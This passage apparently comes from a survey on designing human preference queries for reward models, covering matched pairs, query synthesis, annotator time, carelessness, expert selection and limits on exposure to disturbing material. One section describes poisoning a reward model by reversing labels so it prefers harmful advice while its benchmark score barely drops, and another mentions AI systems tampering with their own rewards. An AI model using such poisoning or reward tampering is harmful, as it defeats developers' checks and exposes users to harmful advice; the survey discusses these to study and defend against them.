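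Changing only one feature is difficult. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), only 14 of 60 image pairs were identical outside the edited area. If the repaired version always carries traces of editing, a reward model could learn to reward those traces. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, avoid a similar problem in text by generating harmful and sound advice in separate passes, matched for length and hedging. They worry that a model writing both at once would exaggerate the contrast in style. But writing them separately probably leaves more accidental differences than editing does.

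Matched pairs show whether harm affects the reward model's scores, but not whether other features do too. *DynaCF* (2026) tests for the effect of style by changing a preferred reply's formatting, length or tone while keeping its content. If the reward model then scores the other reply higher, it was relying on style.

A matched pair can also be too easy, for example when almost everyone rejects a tenfold overdose. The designer can then generate the intermediate replies needed for a chain of comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead avoids easy pairs by having the stronger of two language models write the bad replies.

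A matched pair can be too hard for the reward model. Helbling and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, and each was 0.2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on matched images than on ordinary ones. The most common mistake was to call both images safe. One model was more likely to make errors when its image encoder represented the two images similarly. Matched pairs can therefore expose distinctions that a model's features leave out.

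### Realism against information

The most informative query may be one that people cannot understand. Suppose an imagined video of a car braking at the edge of the road has J = 0.6 and log p = −10, while one in which the car jumps across the map has J = 0.9 and log p = −40. The search picks the impossible jump when λ = 0 and the braking car when λ is above 0.01.

Reddy and colleagues found that an intermediate penalty worked best for handwritten digits, while navigation worked best without one. In the racing game, they had to restrict the search to changes that the generative model predicted and start every video from a real situation, because the queries were otherwise incomprehensible.

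Unrealistic queries can also produce wrong labels. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a neutral score when a video was too blurry to follow. If the generative model renders a certain kind of danger too blurrily to follow, that danger is labelled harmless in the training data.

Too strong a penalty can exclude the failures the developer is looking for. ReQueST's penalty doesn't apply to the agent's own choices, so a car may swerve off the road, but it does penalise unusual starting situations. A fluency term for text penalises every unlikely word. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times less probable than an ordinary one, its log-probability is 9.2 lower, so with a weight of 0.1 its J must be 0.92 higher for it to score as high. Generating replies with a model more likely to produce harmful ones, as REFORM does, reduces this penalty.

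### What the generator can't imagine

Query synthesis can only cover failures that the generator can produce. In the digit test, the labelled examples and the baselines' queries covered only 5 to 9, and the final evaluation covered only 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but its generative model had been trained on images of all ten digits. CRED varies only the parts of a scene that its designers made adjustable. REFORM's generators are trained on the same dataset as the reward model, so they are unlikely to produce a type of harm that the dataset lacks.

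Annotators also have to recognise the harm, which Rahtz and colleagues expect to become harder as AI systems find subtler ways to tamper with their own rewards. When the searches stop finding errors, the developer has learned something about the reward model, but can't tell whether the remaining errors are rare or the generator just can't produce them. Random audits of the real policy are therefore still necessary.

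### Harm from the material itself

Unlike an imagined car crash, which hurts nobody, generated weapon instructions may be as usable as real ones. Developers who synthesise harmful text must therefore keep it secure, and annotators must read it. In the process, developers often also create a model that readily writes such text.

The data can do damage even if it contains nothing a criminal could use. Puri and Prakash further trained an existing reward model on 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound advice about medicine or finance, with the labels reversed so that the harmful advice was marked as preferred. On 799 new pairs, the original model never preferred the harmful reply. After the added training, it preferred the harmful reply in 86 to 97 per cent of the pairs from the seven areas which that training did not cover, such as law and home repairs. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell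 by only about five points, so a developer who checked only that score might not notice the change. A saboteur could reverse the labels this way, but so could a developer who mixes up which column holds the preferred reply.

Narrow training carries risks even when the labels are correct. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and rewarded the politer answer in each pair. It then preferred harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of test pairs, and the average reward gap between sound and harmful replies shrank from 37 to 3. A developer who adds generated pairs on one type of harm should therefore test the reward model on several other types before using it to train a policy.

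## Annotator effort, mistakes and exposure to harm

Annotators have to read the generated failures, along with everything else that needs a label. Long replies take longer to judge than short ones, a medical question may need a doctor, and violent material can upset the person who reads it. A budget that only counts comparisons doesn't account for these differences. Annotators also get tired, and in an adaptive design they may have to wait between rounds.

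### Information per minute

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed seven people as they compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, and the slowest reader's median was almost four times the fastest reader's. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid its participants, 5.2 minutes would cost $1.21.

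When times differ this much, the designer should compare queries by information per minute. Suppose annotators need 90 seconds to choose between two equally good replies and 45 seconds when the reward gap is 1. The equal pair gives 0.25 units of information, or 0.17 a minute, while the unequal pair gives 0.197 units, or 0.26 a minute. The unequal pair gives more information per minute as long as it takes less than 79 per cent of the time that the equal pair takes.

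Those times are invented, and a standard psychological model predicts a much smaller difference. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is proportional to tanh(d/2)/(d/2), where d is the reward gap. A comparison with a gap of 1 takes 92 per cent as long as a tie, and adding the same reading time to both moves that ratio closer to 1. Under this model, ties still give the most information per unit of time.

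*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the same model to learn from decision times, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. If the model is exactly right and the developer knows the annotator's threshold, a choice and its decision time together provide tanh(d/2)/(2d) units of information for a gap of d. For a tie, this is 0.25, the same as for the choice alone. For a gap of 4, it is 0.12, compared with 0.018 for the choice alone. Timing could therefore help most with obvious safety comparisons, where choices alone reveal little about severity.

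Evidence from language-model data is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four crowdworkers' answers for each pair. The models were trained to predict larger reward gaps for faster answers, with each worker's times compared only with that worker's other times. They did poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it.

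Agreement among the four workers was a better guide to preference strength. Using it in training added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and matched the results of ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But four answers cost four times as much as one, and the experiment does not show whether single answers on four times as many pairs would have done better.

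### Careless and tired annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness as coin-flipping. An annotator judges a pair properly with probability η and otherwise answers at random. The better output then wins with probability q = ηp + (1−η)/2, and the information about the reward gap falls from p(1−p) to

[ηp(1−p)]² / [q(1−q)]

| Reward gap | Information if every answer is careful | Information if 10% are random | Share that remains |
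|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.151 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 4% |

Carelessness distorts obvious comparisons the most. When two outputs' scores differ by 6, a careful annotator picks the worse one about once in 400 answers and a coin-flipper picks it half the time, so nearly all the wrong answers come from carelessness. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for carelessness, so it underestimates large gaps. If a tenth of answers are coin flips, the better output wins at most 95 per cent of the time, and a true gap of 10 is estimated as 2.9 even with unlimited answers.

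Intermediate outputs become much more valuable when annotators are sometimes careless. In the earlier example of the correct dose and the tenfold dose, the variance of a direct estimate rises from 405/n to about 10,000/n, but with two intermediate replies it rises only from 86/n to 134/n. Both of the higher figures assume that the developer knows how often annotators are careless.

It is difficult to tell how careful an annotator is when the options in most pairs are close in quality. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's answers to judge this reliably. They recommend repeating some questions to the same annotator instead, which works well if each person has a stable preference. But someone who is indifferent between the options will contradict an earlier answer half the time, as often as someone answering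 at random.

Obvious pairs, such as a correct dose and a fatal one, avoid this problem and make good attention checks. An annotator who guesses at random on 10 per cent of comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of failing each check, and so a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 59. Speed is a weaker sign of inattention. The fastest reader in the story study was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and the researchers kept that person's answers.

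Even attentive people sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a reply "much better" (73.9 per cent) rather than "slightly better" (58.6 per cent), but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

Tired annotators may start giving the same answer repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that three people labelling sentiment produced longer runs of identical labels in later batches, and that agreement fell most steeply in those batches. Similar texts in a row could also produce such runs. Designers of comparison queries can rule out this explanation by randomising which output appears on the left. A long run of "left" answers would then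 be due to either chance or poor annotation.

Randomising the order also reduces the bias from annotators favouring whichever reply comes first. If annotators choose the first of two equal replies 60 per cent of the time, the bias is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.4. A developer who always shows the harmful reply second would add 0.4 to every estimated gap. Random order removes most of this bias, and including position in the fitted model removes the rest.

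### Questions that people find easy

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether questions chosen for information gain are also easier to answer. They recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a task with a real robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier on every task. In the two simulations, they were also less likely to say the options in the information-gain questions looked the same, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

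Volume removal is a weak baseline because it favours comparisons between nearly identical options. In tests with simulated users, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. The human participants had also ranked the relevant features beforehand to help them answer consistently, which annotators don't normally do.

The penalty that Bıyık and colleagues subtract from each question's gain can reflect more than time. It can rise with the number of similar questions a person has already answered, or be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature. But subtracting a penalty requires choosing how many bits to deduct for a given amount of effort. Suppose one question yields 0.6 bits and takes 90 seconds, while another yields 0.4 bits and takes 45 seconds. The first is better if the penalty is 0.002 bits per second, and the second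 is better if it is 0.005.

### Rankings, ties and rejections

An annotator who has read several replies can rank them instead of only choosing between two. Suppose they pick the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, with each choice following the multi-item version of the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards are nearly equal, a choice among k replies gives as much information as 2(k−1)/k ordinary comparisons. The table applies this to four replies, assuming 30 seconds to read each reply and 15 to 60 seconds to decide.

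| Question | Worth in comparisons | Seconds | Worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 75 | 0.8 |
| Best of four | 1.5 | 150 | 0.6 |
| Best and worst of four | 2.8 | 165 | 1.0 |
| Full ranking of four | 3.8 | 180 | 1.3 |

Asking annotators only for the best of four replies wastes much of their reading. A full ranking of the four yields more information per minute than separate pairs, as long as it takes less than about 4.8 minutes. Its six pairs carry only as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons, and by the same formula the 28 pairs from a ranking of eight replies carry as much as 10.6. However, one careless ranking spoils several comparisons at once.

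An "about equal" option takes almost no extra time. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, people state a preference only if they perceive a minimum difference. With the threshold used in that model, the option raises the information in an answer from 0.25 to 0.29 for a tie, and from 0.018 to 0.045 for a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, people choose "about equal" more often than they choose the worse output, so the answers vary more.

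Developers often discard these answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 821 usable judgments, of which 148 were ties, but used only 291 clear preferences to train and test its reward model. Dropping ties makes reward gaps look larger than they are. Under the model above, a true gap of 1 looks like 1.4.

A "both unacceptable" option, like Rho and Lee's, makes it harder to estimate the gap between two bad replies. For replies with rewards of 3 and 2, where rejection has a reward of zero, the variance of the estimated gap is 5.3/n with the option and 5.1/n without it. For rewards of −2 and −3, the variance with the option rises to 33/n, because most annotators reject both replies and don't say which is worse. Asking annotators which reply is better and then whether each is acceptable collects both kinds of information, and they only have to read the replies once.

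Comparisons don't always take the least annotator effort. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) found that testing whether a classifier treats groups fairly requires about twice as many compared pairs as individually labelled items. The paper justifies the extra comparisons by citing earlier research that comparing is less mentally demanding, but it didn't measure this itself. By its figures, comparisons save effort only if each one takes less than about half the effort of a label.

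*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators took 45.2 seconds for each binary choice, 52.8 seconds with a five-point scale, and 38.1 seconds with the paper's own format, which also records hesitation. A separate group of only five annotators used each format, so the differences could come from some groups having faster annotators.

### Choosing whom to ask

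Expert time is scarce. In *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024), 44 programming teachers compared hints for beginners, and each set of 25 hints needed at least eight teachers. When only some annotators are experts, a designer can save them for the questions where they help most.

The usual model gives each annotator a reliability k, so that the probability p of choosing the better output is the logistic function of k times the reward gap. Each answer gives k²p(1−p) units of information about the gap. Suppose k is 2 for a doctor answering medical questions and 1 for a crowdworker. For a gap of 0.5, the doctor's answer gives 0.79 units and the crowdworker's 0.24, so the doctor is better value at up to 3.3 times the price. For a gap of 4, the crowdworker's answer gives 13 times as much information as the doctor's, because the doctor almost never makes a mistake.

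*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that asking less rational annotators is often more informative. This applies only to people whose mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between the two options widens. For a gap of 4, an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 gives 0.026 units of information, compared with 0.018 from one with a reliability of 1. If the second annotator flips a coin for a tenth of the answers, the 0.018 falls to 0.004. The developer also has to know each annotator's reliability, because low reliability makes a wide gap look narrow.

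Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use D-optimality to choose both the pair to compare and the annotator to ask, and let each annotator's reliability vary by subject. They prove that, with enough data, this estimates the reward more precisely than actively choosing only the pairs, only the annotators, or neither. Their main theory assumes the reliabilities are known, but in practice they estimate them from earlier answers. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also account for what each annotator charges, and decide when to ask as well as whom to ask.

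A simpler method is to choose the question first and then the best person to answer it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) contrasts this with choosing both together, for example by multiplying a question's usefulness by a person's expected performance. Choosing both together can avoid useful questions that nobody available can answer. But either method can send most of the hard or disturbing questions to the same few people, so the designer also needs to limit each person's workload.

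### When disagreement reflects different values

A reliability score counts disagreement as error, but annotators may disagree because they want different things. Suppose a reply with strict dieting advice is slightly better than another reply for 80 per cent of people (a reward gap of 1) and much worse for the 20 per cent who have had an eating disorder (a gap of −6). The dieting reply wins 59 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives it an advantage of 0.34, even though the average gap is −0.4. A selection rule that favours near-ties would keep choosing this pair, although more answers would only confirm the split.

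Asking people the same question twice can help distinguish the two explanations. If everyone had the same gap of 0.34, 51 per cent of people would give the same answer both times, compared with 68 per cent in the divided population.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous person answers only once. Their proof assumes that decisions follow the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold for everyone. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between payments at different times. They note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

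Even when a method recovers an average, the average may not be the right target. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey lists alternatives, such as a separate reward for each group or person. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) rejects the assumption that subjective tasks have a single correct label and suggests that the designer may need to select annotators who represent a minority.

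*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that developers handle disagreement very differently and often don't explain why. The right way to handle it depends on the annotators' role. An answer that breaks the developer's safety rules is a mistake if the annotators' job is to apply those rules, but it is closer to a vote if they represent the public. The 67 per cent agreement about safety in Dai and colleagues' project therefore can't show by itself how much of the disagreement was error.

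### Limiting exposure to disturbing material

Labelling violent or abusive material can harm people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In January 2023 *TIME* reported on Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, and the four workers it interviewed described lasting distress. These cases are strong reasons for caution, but they don't show how the risk rises with exposure, so any numerical limit on exposure is partly a guess.

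The most direct way to protect annotators is to ask fewer questions about the worst material. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a reward gap of 6 between an acceptable story and a graphic one, with a standard error of 0.3. Comparing the two directly would take about 4,500 answers, each requiring someone to read the graphic story. With two intermediate stories, about 950 answers are enough, and only about 320 of them involve the graphic story. Rankings also help, because an annotator can read a harmful output once and compare it with three others.

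A daily cap limits how many graphic outputs each annotator sees. At 20 a day, 320 exposures take 16 working days, which the developer can divide among several annotators. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total exposure, and the answers then come from more people, who may apply different standards.

Warnings and opt-outs let annotators protect themselves, but they also change who answers. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators opt out of violent material, and they would have rejected a violent reply 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who stay. The answers from those who stay give a reward gap of 1.10, whereas the full group's answers would have given 1.45. The developer can't correct this by reweighting the answers, because those who opted out gave none about violence.

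Showing annotators a text summary instead of the full output spares them the graphic details, but those details may determine how harmful the output is. "The reply explains how to make a poison" could describe a vague warning or a working recipe, and an annotator who sees only the summary can't tell which.

A language model can also screen material before people see it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the screen blocks 95 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Annotators then see only five harmful outputs, though without warning. But nobody checks the 295 blocked outputs, so the reward model's training depends on the screen's classifications of them. Sending a random tenth of the blocked outputs to volunteers would reveal some of the screen's mistakes, but it would also expose the volunteers to about ten harmful outputs.

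Developers also use models to screen for useful questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to reduce 100 candidate pairs per participant to 15, keeping those in which the user's stored personal information made the most difference. This saves a lot of reading, but the results describe only the pairs the model selected. A language model correctly predicted the participants' clear preferences only 59.6 per cent of the time. That test concerned personal taste, and agreement about obvious harm may well be higher.

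A model can explain a difficult output before a person judges it. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a small study of posts about vaccination, such explanations at least halved the time needed, and participants reported over 60 per cent less exhaustion. However, annotators may adopt the model's mistakes. A developer can check for this by leaving out the explanation on a random share of queries and comparing the answers.
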